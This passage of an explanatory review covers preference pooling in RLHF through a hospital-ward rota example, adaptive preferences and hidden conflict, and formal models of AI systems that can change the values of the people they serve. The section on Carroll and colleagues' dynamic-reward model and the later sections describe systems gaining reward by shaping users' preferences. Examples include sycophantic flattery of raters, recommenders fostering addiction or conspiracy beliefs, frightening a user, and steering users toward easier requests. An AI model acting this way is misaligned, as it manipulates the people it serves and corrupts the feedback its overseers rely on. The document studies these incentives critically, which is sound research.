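Treating disagreement as noise is harmless when the disagreement is noise. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the model ranks options by average utility if people's deviations from the average are independent from one option to the next and follow the same distribution, with a mild condition on its shape. Nurses who all wanted the same rota but sometimes misread a draft late in a shift could meet these conditions. On the ward, the night staff all depart from the average in the same direction on the same rotas, so the ward's nurses do not meet them.

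Nurses who understood the method could also exploit it. If all 60 day nurses pretended to prefer C to B, A would win with a score of 1.2, against 1.0 for C and 0.8 for B. This incentive to misreport is a well-known weakness of Borda count.

In this ward, Borda count can't give C a higher total than B, because all the nurses prefer B to C, so any nurse who prefers C to A also prefers B to A. *AllotNet* (2026), which presents a model for deciding who receives humanitarian aid, is therefore mistaken, at least for this ward, in claiming that Borda count can rank a dominated option highest. Halpern and colleagues identify how this guarantee can fail in a real reward model. The model calculates scores from features that many answers share, so it can't set each answer's score independently, and the scores that best fit all the other comparisons may reverse a unanimous one.

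The optimisation stage of RLHF then magnifies small differences in score. In the idealised version, the trained model's probability of giving an answer is proportional to the original probability times e^(kr), where r is the answer's score and k is the strength of optimisation. If the assistant started out equally likely to draft A and B, B's lead of 0.31 would make it about 1.4 times as likely as A when k is 1, and about 21 times as likely when k is 10. Nurses reading the assistant's drafts would see little sign that most of them had wanted something else.

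### Conflict hidden by adaptation

Suppose the hospital then drops a rule that had always barred night staff from applying for day posts. Fifteen of the 40 night nurses change their ranking to A, B, C, which gives that order 75 supporters and leaves 25 with B, C, A. A now scores 0.75 + 0.75 = 1.5, B scores 0.25 + 1 = 1.25, and C scores 0.25. The assistant will keep drafting B until someone collects new comparisons.

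The earlier comparisons also missed a conflict. In them, each group wanted a better version of the shift it already worked, so nobody seemed to be competing for day posts. Now 75 nurses want day posts, and they will have to compete if the ward still has only 60.

Some of the 15 may have had adaptive preferences, which people form by adjusting to limited or unjust options. Ingrid Robeyns compares the main accounts in LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*. Jon Elster described an unconscious process in which someone stops wanting what she can't have because wanting it is painful, like the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Amartya Sen was more concerned with the consequences for measuring welfare, since a person who is hungry, ill and without shelter can score well on satisfied desires if she has learned to want very little. Martha Nussbaum starts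 from a list of capabilities, meaning real opportunities to do or be things that matter in any human life. She applies the term to people who don't want items on the list because of injustice, ignorance or unreflective habit. Serene Khader requires that the preference be inconsistent with the person's basic flourishing, that she formed it in conditions that were bad for her flourishing, and that we think she wouldn't have formed it in better ones.

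These accounts can differ on whether the same nurse's preference is adaptive. A nurse might have wanted a day post ten years ago, learned that she couldn't apply, and told everyone since that she isn't a morning person. On Elster's account her preference for nights is adaptive whether or not nights are bad for her, but on Khader's it is adaptive only if permanent nights damage something as basic as her health. They may not, since many nurses do well on nights.

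The evidence that adaptation is common is mixed. Tania Burchardt analysed a study that followed British people born in 1970, and found that past deprivation strongly influenced whether sixteen-year-olds who could have stayed in full-time education chose to do so. David Clark reviewed research on developing countries and found only limited support for the adaptation argument. LibreTexts cites both, and concludes that researchers should neither ignore adaptation nor assume it is always present.

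Steven Lukes's theory of power explains why the people who benefit from a hidden conflict may never have to win it. *Social theory and the problem of power* (Social Theory Applied, 2013) quotes him asking whether it is not "the supreme exercise of power" to get other people to want what you want them to want. Earlier theorists had looked at behaviour. Robert Dahl studied who wins open disputes, such as a staff vote that the day nurses carry. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz added the power to keep a dispute off the agenda, as when a manager never lets the staff meeting discuss day posts. Lukes added the power that prevents a dispute from arising, as when the night nurses no longer want day posts, even if nobody planned this.

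Critics object that such theories rarely explain how it happens. *The Demand and Supply of False Consciousness* (Kogelmann, 2025) discusses the complaint that nobody has shown how a ruling class's ideology comes to dominate everyone else. The ward case may not need a grand theory, since a rule and ten years without access to the posts could be enough to explain it. But the night staff's silence alone doesn't prove that explanation. If the hospital had opened the posts and nobody had applied, the simplest explanation would have been that the night staff liked working nights.

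An AI system can hide a conflict in the same way. An assistant that steadily improved the night rota might earn high ratings from night nurses while making them less likely to ask for day shifts. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) implies that no one could tell from the ratings alone whether the assistant had respected the nurses' wishes or shaped them.

Even the 15 changed rankings don't prove adaptation, because a nurse could have changed hers for several reasons:

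| Explanation | Did she want a day post while the rule stood? | What would have led her to say she wanted one? |
|---|---|---|
| She had adapted | No | A real chance of getting one |
| She lacked information | No | Learning, for example, that day shifts end before school does |
| She ranked the rotas as someone who expected to stay on nights | Yes | A direct question |
| She didn't want to seem disloyal to her manager | Yes | An anonymous question |

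Of the explanations for a nurse's changed ranking, only adaptation requires that what she wanted depended on what she could get. A nurse with fixed values might change her ranking for any of the other reasons. Leiter's *How Are Ideologies False?* treats being wrong about what is intrinsically in one's interest as a distinct kind of mistake, and telling a nurse when the day shift ends would not correct it. The developer can't tell from the rankings which explanation is true, but before it dropped the rule, the hospital could have learned a good deal by asking nurses anonymously whether they would take a day post if they could.

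The obvious objection is that this is paternalistic. Forty adults said what they wanted, and someone else suspects that 15 of them didn't really want it. That suspicion can easily be wrong. Khader identifies three common mistakes in diagnosing adaptive preferences. People blame someone's psychology for an outside constraint, mistake a sensible trade-off for an adaptive preference, or fail to recognise a good life in an unfamiliar culture or class. For example, a nurse who works nights so she can look after her father during the day has made a trade-off, and a manager who called it adaptation would be insulting her.

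Not every adaptation is a problem. A nurse who injures her back and comes to enjoy a desk job has adapted sensibly. Breakey points out in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* that few writers reject adaptive preferences altogether.

The best answer to the charge of paternalism is to change the options and leave the choice to the person. Nussbaum (2001), in *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, says that the political goal should be capability rather than actual functioning, so people should have the opportunity whether or not they take it up. The hospital did this when it opened the day posts without moving anyone into them. If the developer had instead rewritten the night staff's answers because it judged that their preferences were adaptive, it would have made the choice for them. Khader's approach similarly starts with discussion. A practitioner who suspects adaptation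 first tries to understand how the preference affects the person's life, then works with her to find a way to change things. Field studies of group deliberation give some idea of how well such discussions work.

This answer doesn't remove paternalism entirely, because someone has to decide which options to open. Nussbaum admits that her list goes against many preferences that women seem to have about their own lives, and that her notion of choice is a moral ideal that doesn't describe how many people reason. Opening an option can also disadvantage other people, such as the day nurses, who now face competition for posts they had thought were safe.

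### Conflict mistaken for a permanent one

Suppose the developer starts recording which shift each nurse works, and finds that day nurses want A while most night nurses want B. This split does not by itself show that the two groups have opposed values. The 15 night nurses who hoped to move to days ranked the rotas exactly as day nurses do, according to the shift they expected to work. Much of the dispute therefore comes from the shifts the hospital assigns.

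A developer can similarly mistake the effect of workload for a difference in standards. The Stanford course *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* gives the example of an assistant that learns from reviewers for a scientific conference. Reviewers with too many papers become less tolerant of mediocre ones. A model that leaves out workload would represent them as having harsher standards, although they might judge the same papers more generously when they had fewer to review.

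The conflict also depends on scarcity. Regular weekday hours for the day staff mean scattered nights only because the ward has no spare nurses to cover the gaps. Suppose that with six more nurses it could run a rota D, with regular days and grouped nights, and that all 100 nurses would prefer D to the other three. They would still disagree about A and B, but the ward would no longer have to resolve that disagreement. The assistant couldn't have learned about the shared preference for D from the comparisons, because nobody had drafted D. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel similarly notes that behaviour gives reliable information only about choices that people actually face.

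Researchers on medical AI have described several ways around apparent conflicts of value. Victor and Bélisle-Pipon (2024), in *Medical AI, Categories of Value Conflict, and Conflict Bypasses*, reviewed 115 papers and found 44 such conflicts. The most common was between accuracy and transparency, which conflict because diagnostic algorithms that doctors can understand are often less accurate. One team whose work they reviewed argued that people often want transparency because they want accountability, which a hospital can secure through its procedures even if nobody can explain the algorithm. Designers can also offer a choice of settings. A navigation aid for people with dementia might have one setting that favours the user's independence and another that favours safety, so that nobody has to pick a single balance for everyone.

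The same approach might work on the ward. If day nurses want regular weekdays mainly to collect their children from school, an after-school club might matter more to them than the choice of rota. If night nurses want blocks of shifts mainly to recover, the hospital could guarantee rest days after any night shift. Whether either idea would succeed depends on why nurses rank the rotas as they do, which the comparisons don't record. A developer who takes the conflict as given will look for the fairest compromise between A and B and leave unchanged the rules and staffing that caused the dispute.

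### Conflicts that survive fair conditions

The 25 nurses who stayed with B, C, A show that circumstances don't explain every preference. They knew about the day posts and could have applied for them, but still wanted grouped nights. Opening the posts has made their position worse, since A now wins on Borda count as well as by majority, and under A they will work scattered nights.

People in the same position can still disagree. Victor and Bélisle-Pipon point out that two people who use the same care robot in the same way may differ about how much privacy they would give up for better care. On the ward, two day nurses with the same hours and similar families might disagree about whether colleagues who observe a religious holiday should have first claim to that day off, or whether everyone should draw lots. Both know all the facts and understand each other's view. More staff would make the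 question come up less often, but wouldn't change what either thinks is fair.

Calling such a conflict a product of context can be a way to dismiss people's views without answering them, as when a manager tells the 25 that they only like nights because they are used to them. Someone could say much the same to the day staff, who object to the new competition for posts partly because they already hold those posts. Their complaint may still be justified if the hospital promised them the posts. Circumstances help explain the preferences on both sides, so anyone who discounts only one side's preferences for this reason is favoring the other side.

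Explaining a conflict by its context implies a prediction that the hospital can test. If managers believe the 25 nurses would prefer days after trying them, they can offer six months on days with a guaranteed return to nights, then ask again. Without such a test, they have no good reason to give less weight to the nurses' stated preference. Even if better staffing would end the conflict next year, it still affects nurses who need to sleep this month.

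However, a lasting conflict doesn't always call for compromise. Some preferences are about how other people should live or work, and Gabriel observes that these can restrict other people's freedom and that some are malicious. The Stanford course's example is the view that junior reviewers should handle the tedious papers. Some day-shift nurses may likewise think that newcomers should work nights because they once had to. The course, drawing on Sen's work, suggests that an assistant may override a preference when acting on it would seriously harm others, when the person formed it in poor conditions such as exhaustion, or when many people acting on it would together cause harm. It also warns that "community standards" may just be the habits of the dominant group.

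### What better pooling can and cannot repair

Better pooling methods help most when disagreement has been treated as noise. The simplest improvement is to record what the original data left out. If the developer labels each answer "day" or "night" and fits separate scores for the two groups, each group's ranking comes out correctly. Stanford's course similarly accounts for workload by subtracting λn from a reviewer's score for a paper, where n is the number of papers she has to review and λ measures how quickly her willingness falls as n grows. Estimating these additional quantities requires more data.

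Recent models extend the idea to many people or contexts. *AllotNet* combines several sets of weights according to the recorded features of each case. Its validation used a synthetic population with preferences planted in advance. This can show that the method recovers those preferences, but not that real people's judgments have the same structure. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes a method that learns a small number of basic reward functions and gives each rater her own mixture of them. Two such functions would be enough for the ward. The method still requires developers to record which rater gave each answer.

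Even when nobody has recorded the context, a developer can detect that something is missing. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a distributional method that estimates a range of possible scores for each option. On the ward, A should get a wide range because it is one group's favourite and the other's last choice. They tested the method on chatbot comparisons in which raters judged half the pairs by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. With one version of the method, the answers accounted for 89% of the variation in scores when the researchers used only the helpfulness comparisons, and 77% when they used only the harmlessness ones. When they used both, the answers accounted for only 53%, which suggests that the raters had used different criteria. The method doesn't reveal what those criteria were or which raters used each one.

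Inferring the missing groups is harder. An even split between two options could mean that everyone is indifferent, or that two equal groups have strong opposing preferences. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that pairwise choices alone can't identify hidden types of rater, and that developers need rankings of three or more options. But Halpern and colleagues report work in which two comparisons from each person are enough, under stronger assumptions about how preferences relate to the features of the answers. The ward is an unusually easy case because nobody prefers C to B, so if every nurse has a consistent ranking, only one mix of rankings fits the percentages.

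Response times may help show how strongly people feel. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) uses a psychological model in which a person gathers noisy evidence about two options until the evidence reaches a threshold, so a quick answer suggests that the person values one option much more than the other. The analysis assumes that everyone has the same threshold. If a night nurse answers slowly at five in the morning because she is tired, the method could underestimate how strongly she feels.

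Developers can also make the result less sensitive to duplicate drafts. With 75 nurses now ranking A first, A leads B by 1.5 to 1.25, but replacing C with three near-copies would put B ahead by 3.25 to 3. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to drafts that closely resemble others, though someone still has to decide what counts as close.

Even with a perfect record of who wants what, somebody must still decide how to weigh the groups, because the ward can run only one rota at a time. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) makes the general point that pluralistic methods change who the voters are but don't by themselves fix the voting rule's faults. Nash learning from human feedback is an alternative rule that looks for a policy no other policy can beat in head-to-head comparisons. With the original 60–40 split, it would select A every time, and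 the 40 night nurses would always get their last choice.

If one majority preferred rota A to B, another preferred B to C and a third preferred C to A, Nash learning would alternate among the three, because no single rota could represent opinion on the ward. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proposes aligning with each group in proportion to its share of the population. On the original ward, a simple version would use rota A for six months out of ten and rota B for the other four. All of these rules are defensible, and more accurate scores won't show which one is fair.

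Pooling can do little about adaptation, and recording people's groups may make it harder to notice. If the developer had labelled the night staff's answers before the posts opened, the assistant would have confidently learned that they wanted B. An assistant personalised to each nurse would have gone further and looked for the best night shifts for the woman who says she isn't a morning person. Analysts of large surveys can check whether people's aspirations vary with class, caste or gender, as Burchardt did with past deprivation. But LibreTexts cautions that this may only show where adaptation is likely, and that researchers can't always remove its effects from the data.

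Weighting A, B and C also cannot produce rota D, or reveal that night staff would like day posts if they could have them. Those possibilities depend on the budget and the rules, which neither the nurses nor the developer control. Patients have a stake in how tired their nurses are, but nobody asked them to compare the rotas. For similar reasons, LaCroix (2026) argues in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* that alignment is a problem of governance as well as engineering, because the outcome depends on whose interests count in practice and whether the people affected can contest the decisions.

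## Formal models of values that an AI system can change

Standard training methods don't model how an AI system affects the people whose judgments it learns from. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) adds this effect by letting the system's actions change how a person scores outcomes. Researchers can use the model to work out when training would favour causing such a change, but they need experiments to find out how easily real people change.

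### Making the reward function part of the state

Researchers usually represent an AI system that acts over time as a Markov decision process. This model has a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function that scores each step. Training searches for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total reward.

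In a dynamic-reward Markov decision process, Carroll and colleagues replace the single reward function with a family of them. Each one, written R_θ, contains the scores a person would give in the cognitive state θ, which covers anything that affects her evaluations, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The transition function becomes

T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

This is the probability that the world moves from state s to s′, and the person from θ to θ′, when the system takes action a. The system's actions can now change her reward function as well as the state of the world.

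Each of these reward functions can score any event, including one that happens while the person is in a different cognitive state. People often make such judgments. For example, a man who has never gambled may have firm views about whether a casino should send him offers if he became addicted and wanted them. A modeller could instead write a single reward function that takes θ as an input, but Carroll and colleagues point out that this is naturally read as scoring each moment by the person's state at that moment, which would implicitly decide which scores should count.

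Carroll and colleagues define a person's reward function as whatever the best available learning technique would infer from her at the time. It can change because she is hungry or has learned a new fact, even if the same things still matter to her. A change in θ therefore makes last month's scores wrong but doesn't prove that her values have changed. They accept this looseness because they doubt that anyone can recover a "true" reward function from people's inconsistent and biased answers.

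### A two-month example

Suppose an assistant plans Ines's evenings for two months, choosing one plan at the start and keeping to it. At first, Ines cares more about her friends than her career, so she values a month of evenings with friends at 5 and a month of extra work at 2. If the plan fills the first month with work, her values change by the second month, and she then values a month of work at 9 and a month with friends at 3.

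| Values used to judge both months | Friends | Work | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those she starts with | 5 + 5 = 10 | 2 + 2 = 4 | Friends |
| Those she holds at each moment | 5 + 5 = 10 | 2 + 9 = 11 | Work |
| Those she ends up with | 5 + 5 = 10 | 9 + 9 = 18 | Work |

The friends plan scores 10 in every row because it doesn't change her values. If we apply her new values to both plans, whichever one she follows, the work plan scores 18 and the friends plan scores 6. Under her old values, the scores are 4 and 10. Carroll and colleagues call a case normatively ambiguous when, as here, no policy is best by every reward function the person could come to have.

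### Why training on a fixed reward can favour influence

A developer who assumes fixed values adds up a single reward R over time and never specifies which θ the scores come from, so the method of collecting the scores determines it by default. Recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning usually count clicks or other engagement as it happens, so each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. In Ines's case, changing her scores 11 under this objective, and leaving her unchanged scores 10. The algorithm can learn to change users without any concept of persuasion, because users' reactions are part of the environment it learns from, and actions that make users easier to please earn more reward.

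Carroll and colleagues use a thought experiment to illustrate how an AI system could gain by changing a person's values. In a cooking video game, a player comes to enjoy whichever task she does most. Each soup takes three onions but only one plate, so a player who enjoys delivering onions gets more enjoyment from each soup than one who enjoys delivering plates. A robot teammate that maximises her enjoyment at each moment would therefore gain by blocking the plates until she gives up and takes over the onions.

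In this model, an objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that is optimal under it makes the person's reward function develop differently than it would under an inaction policy, in which the system does nothing. The definition deliberately includes side effects, so an objective can meet it even if the system is not trying to influence the person.

The best choice depends on the length of time that training takes into account. Over one month, friends give a total reward of 5 and work gives 2, but over a year friends give 60 and work gives 101. Carroll and colleagues consider simple cases with two reward functions, no chance events and an irreversible change. They prove that influence becomes optimal over a long enough period if the average reward after the change can exceed the best average without it. Even if Ines's new values made a month of work worth only 5.1, changing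 her values would give more total reward than leaving them alone in any plan of 32 months or more.

Training the system to optimize only for short-term results doesn't solve the problem, because some kinds of influence work immediately. Clickbait, for example, gets more clicks today but makes users trust the site less later. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait, but Carroll and colleagues warn that a longer horizon could also let a recommender discover addictive patterns that take time to build.

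Carroll and colleagues compare standard RLHF for language models to judging by final values, since raters compare answers after reading them. A model can then earn a higher score by flattering the rater or hiding information, which they suggest helps explain sycophancy. The comparison is loose, because they also list RLHF as an example of a short-sighted objective, and a rater who reads two answers has little time to change her values.

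### Eight notions of alignment

The paper compares eight rules for deciding which scores an AI system should maximise. The table applies them to Ines, assuming that the friends plan counts as inaction and that her values would not have changed without the assistant.

| Notion | Scores that count | Choice for Ines |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Her scores at each moment | Work |
| Final reward | Her scores at the end | Work |
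| Initial reward | Her scores at the start | Friends |
| Natural shifts reward | The scores she would have developed without the system | Friends |
| Constrained real-time reward | Her scores at each moment, if the system leaves their development unchanged | Friends |
| Myopic reward | Her present scores, for the present step only | Friends |
| Privileged reward | The scores the designer considers correct | Depends on the designer |
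| ParetoUD | All the scores she could come to have | Friends |

Real-time reward appeals to anyone who thinks the person living through a moment should judge it. But it requires a point under Ines's old values to mean the same as a point under her new ones. If she had rated a month of work at 0 instead of 2, work would have lost 9 to 10. Each earlier or later self could therefore win by exaggerating, and Carroll and colleagues show that the exaggeration would have no natural limit.

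Maximizing real-time reward can even lead to a choice that every version of the person rejects. Suppose Ines's new values rate a month with friends at 10 instead of 3, with everything else unchanged. Friends then score higher than work under both sets of values, 10 to 4 under the old and 20 to 18 under the new. Yet the real-time total is still higher for work, 11 to 10, because a month of work makes her rate both activities higher.

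The argument for final reward is that people often judge better in hindsight, but it fails when the system has shaped their later judgement. In the paper's main example, Bob rates a day of conspiracy theories at −100 and a day without them at 10. After exposure, he believes the theories and rates a day of them at 100. Real-time reward favours exposing him if the plan covers at least three days; over three days, the totals are 100 with exposure and 30 without. Final reward favours exposure even in a one-day plan because it ignores his earlier values.

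Initial reward would protect Bob if he started out sceptical. If he started as a believer, the assistant would have to keep him a believer and pull him back if he changed his mind. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Collecting his views again every few months might not help because, as a believer, he would ask for more of the same.

Serving a person's initial values can also lead a system to change them. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet although he would hate being one. An assistant that serves his original ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there even though he is miserable. In another example, Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, but always drinks one less than he aims for. The assistant's best plan by his initial values is to frighten him about dehydration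 until he aims for three. He then drinks two, as he first wanted, but his own rating of his situation falls from −1 to −5.

Natural shifts reward avoids some lock-in by using the values people would have developed on their own, but it leads to the same treatment of Charlie and the poet, neither of whom would have changed without the assistant. It also leaves no room for helping people develop better values than they would have naturally. Constrained real-time reward goes further and forbids any influence on how values develop, which would rule out much of what people want from a tutor or a therapy app. It led to the default action in all five worked examples.

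Myopic reward makes a system less capable and still permits clickbait. Privileged reward requires the designer to choose which scores to use, and it works if those are the right ones, for instance those a person would give if she were better informed. But a system that maximises one set of scores can still change the person so that her own scores differ from them, as the example of the poet shows.

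ParetoUD, which Carroll and colleagues devised, is the most cautious about harm. A policy qualifies only if it scores at least as high as inaction under every reward function the person could come to have. The system then picks a qualifying policy that no other policy outscores under one reward function without scoring lower under another. The work plan does not qualify because it scores 4 under Ines's old values, while inaction scores 10. The drawback is that inaction may be the only policy that qualifies, as it is for Bob.

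Charlie's case shows another weakness in ParetoUD. ParetoUD allows the assistant to frighten him because, in every cognitive state he could reach, he would rather drink more than one unit. Each set of scores is based on a fixed level of anxiety, so none of them reflects the anxiety the assistant caused. Carroll and colleagues mark this outcome as hard to assess and acknowledge that their reward functions can't directly score a move from one set of values to another.

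### Whether any policy can count as optimal

Scores alone may not contain enough information to choose among these notions. Carroll and colleagues describe Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her phone. She doesn't want an AI trainer to nudge her to exercise, but once she has exercised, she is glad of the nudges and wants more. Her scores are identical to Bob's, so any rule that uses only scores must treat the two cases the same way, even though many people would approve of the nudges and object to the conspiracy theories.

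One could reply that the model leaves out what distinguishes Bob's case from Diana's, such as whether the system told the truth. The researchers accept that a fuller description might help, but doubt that anyone could elicit every relevant fact in practice. The reply still has some force, because Christman's test of autonomy depends on a desire's history, and a system can record at least part of that history. The two cases show that scores are insufficient, but each may still have a right answer.

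Carroll and colleagues conclude that there may be no definitive notion of optimal behaviour when preferences change. Each of their small invented examples proves that a particular notion can fail, but the examples don't rule out a successful notion beyond the eight considered. However, a real developer would face a harder problem, because the examples assume that the system knows every reward function and how each action changes it.

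The researchers see a practical trade-off. Developers can build systems that act only where the benefit is clear, and so often do nothing, or they can decide which kinds of influence are acceptable and risk being wrong. The researchers find it somewhat reassuring that people manage to help friends whose preferences change without a theory of what is optimal. The comparison has limits, because a developer's bad rule affects every user rather than one friend.

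### Steering people towards easier requests

A system can also gain by changing what people ask for without changing their values. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider an assistant with a reward function R(s, c), where s is the current state and c is the context, such as the user's latest instruction. Including the context lets users set the task, but if training maximises the sum of rewards across contexts, the assistant has an incentive to get into high-scoring contexts and stay there.

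Suppose an assistant typically earns 9 points for sorting a user's photographs and 4 for helping with her tax return. When she is about to start on her taxes, the assistant gains 5 points by persuading her to do the photographs first, even though she may want her taxes done as much as ever. This incentive has the same structure as the one in real-time reward, with the context in place of θ.

The proposed remedy is to give the system preferences that are complete only within a fixed schedule of contexts. If the schedule is "taxes on Monday, photographs on Tuesday", the system ranks every way of carrying it out and tries to do both jobs well. It does not rank any of those outcomes against the outcomes of a week spent entirely on photographs. This is a preferential gap, as in Chang's choice between law and music, so one extra point for the photographs would not create a preference.

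Decision theorists have long objected that incomplete preferences leave an agent open to exploitation. Suppose an agent prefers a good apple to a bruised one but can't compare either with a pear. A trader could get the agent to swap the good apple for the pear and then the pear for the bruised apple. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite work showing that an agent can avoid this loss by refusing anything worse than an option it has already turned down.

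The practical difficulty is greater, since Zhi-Xuan and colleagues admit that nobody knows how to build such preferences into a system at scale. They add that an existing scheme for a related problem, training agents to be neutral about being shut down, may not apply to changes of context. They also think ordinary context-sensitive rewards may be adequate for systems with a narrow enough scope. Even a successful version of the proposal would remove only the system's reliable tendency to steer people. The system could still steer them by accident, and the proposal doesn't stop it from changing a user's values while working on her task.

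### Limits on how a system may change people

*Constructive Alignment*, by Max Kanwal and Caryn Tran, extends the dynamic-reward model by limiting how a system may change the person. It models preferences in more detail, using four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, long-term commitments tied to identity, and abstract values such as security or benevolence. On a single evening, Ines might want to sleep, need to finish a report, think of herself as a loyal friend, and value achievement. The layers can change at different speeds, and the paper describes abstract values as relatively persistent.

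The control model tracks the world, the person's preferences and her beliefs from one period to the next. It separates the AI system's action, which training determines, from the "interaction structure", which designers and institutions set. The interaction structure is how the system presents information, frames options and asks questions. The model can therefore distinguish changes in her factual beliefs from changes in what she cares about, and the effects of learned behaviour from those of the interface. θ blurs or leaves out these distinctions.

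The system tries to increase the person's well-being, subject to five conditions that Kanwal and Tran call meta-preferences.

| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Conflict between the person's layers of preference, added up over time, stays below a tolerance |
| Reflective endorsement | Judged by her preferences at the end, her dissatisfaction with what happened stays below a tolerance |
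| Bounded influence | Her preferences stay close to those she would have had under a baseline policy |
| Epistemic integrity | Expected factual error in the beliefs behind her preferences doesn't increase |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | The less certain the system is of her preferences, the more it keeps her options open |

They give formulas for the first four and describe empowerment only in words. They do not specify how to measure conflict or distance, where to set the tolerances, or which baseline to use.

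### Testing the conditions

Epistemic integrity is the easiest to measure, at least where the facts are known. Researchers can quiz users before and after they use a system, or score their forecasts. If a user puts the chance of rain at 30%, the assistant persuades her that it is 80%, and it rains, her squared error falls from 0.49 to 0.04. But the condition does not limit persuasion by true statements. An assistant could turn Ines towards her career by accurately reporting every promotion among her colleagues.

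Surveys could measure reflective endorsement, but the condition has the same main fault as final reward. A change passes if the system alters people so thoroughly that none of them object. Ines, for example, rates the work plan at 18 after two months and has no regrets, so the change passes.

Inner coherence has a different flaw. Kanwal and Tran describe its tolerance as the amount of conflict a system may induce, but their formula also counts conflict the person already had. Suppose a smoker who wants to quit has a conflict score of 0.5 a day, and the tolerance is 10 over 30 days. If the assistant does nothing, the total is 15, so its policy is inadmissible. The assistant could comply either by helping her quit or by persuading her to stop wanting to quit.

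The formula for bounded influence also falls short of what the paper claims for it. In each period, it measures the gap between the person's expected preferences under the system and under the baseline. Kanwal and Tran cap this gap to limit the speed of change, but the cap limits total distance from the baseline instead. A system could therefore shift someone's preferences all the way to the cap overnight and still satisfy the formula, yet violate it by shifting them slightly further over ten years. Averaging can also hide influence. If a news assistant is equally likely to push a moderate reader far to the left or far to the right, her expected position stays in the centre and the gap is zero. Carroll and colleagues' definition would detect this influence because it compares the probabilities of whole paths.

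Better formulas could fix those problems, but the baseline is harder to fix. Nobody can observe what Ines would have valued without the assistant. A randomised trial could estimate the average difference between people with and without one, but not the difference for her. The choice of baseline can also determine the result. A software tutor may change a pupil greatly compared with no tutor, but hardly at all compared with a human tutor. Kanwal and Tran suggest the human tutor as a possible standard for education. They concede that a baseline of no intervention is unsuitable when people are already on a path that involves addiction, discrimination or violence.

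Researchers often measure empowerment by how much information a person's actions carry about what happens next. Four choices that reliably lead to four different outcomes score two bits, while four that all lead to the same outcome score zero. A choice between four breakfast cereals therefore scores the same as a choice between four careers, so someone has to judge which options matter.

The conditions therefore bring in fixed standards. They are based on a target that Kanwal and Tran call the person's true experienced well-being, which includes objective flourishing and which they say nobody can observe directly. They describe the conditions as normative choices that are not uniquely correct. A fixed rule about how to treat people is often easier to defend than a fixed account of what they want. For example, a school can forbid its teachers to lie without deciding which subjects pupils should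 come to love. But a numerical limit on how far someone's preferences may move is much more open to dispute than a ban on lying. Letting users set their own limits would help only if the system couldn't influence those choices too, so there has to be at least one standard that the system can't influence.

### Learning how people change

To use any of these models, a developer would have to learn how people's reward functions change. Carroll and colleagues outline a procedure in which the developer gathers people in many cognitive states, learns a reward function for each state, and then follows people over time to estimate how they move between states. This assumes that different people can share a cognitive state and change in the same ways. The closest work they know of, from 2022, used users' histories to infer their preferences and how those preferences changed, but the users were simulated.

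The way preferences are measured can affect the answers people give. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) describes training people and designing interfaces so that people's comparisons better fit the model of preference that the learning algorithm assumes. The aim is to influence the preferences people express without changing their underlying reward function. Under Carroll and colleagues' definition, though, a person's reward function is whatever the learning technique infers, so a new interface could appear to change it immediately. In Kanwal and Tran's model, the interface is part of the interaction structure, which can affect people's preferences as well as their answers. A trial that compares people's scores before and after months of using an assistant would have to keep the questions and interface the same. Otherwise, researchers could mistake a change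 in measurement for a change in values.

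## Experiments on how context, other people and AI change preferences

Researchers have tested how easily people's preferences change by randomly assigning them to different wordings of a question, different information about what others think, or different AI systems. Because assignment is random, a reliable average difference between the groups must come from what the researchers varied. Most of these experiments recorded choices or opinions, often less than an hour later, so the difference may not be one in values.

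### Changing the question

In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971), Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered students pairs of bets. In one pair, the safe bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The long shot gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. The two are worth almost the same on average, $3.95 and $3.94. The students first chose between the bets in each pair, and later named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Of 173 students, 73% put a higher price on the long shot every time they had chosen the safe bet. Lichtenstein and Slovic proposed that people who name a price start from the amount they could win and don't adjust far enough for the odds, whereas people who choose focus more on the odds.

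The students in that first experiment weren't playing for money, so they may have answered carelessly, but Lichtenstein and Slovic later found the same pattern among gamblers risking their own money in a Las Vegas casino. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to eliminate the effect in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979). When their students chose the safe bet, they reversed that preference about 56% of the time with nothing at stake and about 70% of the time when playing for real money.

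A developer who asked these students which bet was better would score the safe bet higher. Asking them to value each bet in dollars would lead the developer to score the long shot higher, so no single pair of scores fits both sets of answers.

Wording can have a similar effect. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students to imagine a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group of 152 chose between saving 200 people for certain and a one-third chance of saving all 600. Another group of 155 chose between 400 people dying for certain and a one-third chance that nobody would die. The options are the same in both versions, but 72% took the certain option when it was described as saving lives, and only 22% when it was described as people dying.

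Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, repeated the experiment with more than 6,000 people in 36 samples and found the same effect, but smaller. It was about 0.6 on Cohen's d, which expresses the difference between two groups in standard deviations, compared with about 1.1 in the original experiment. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

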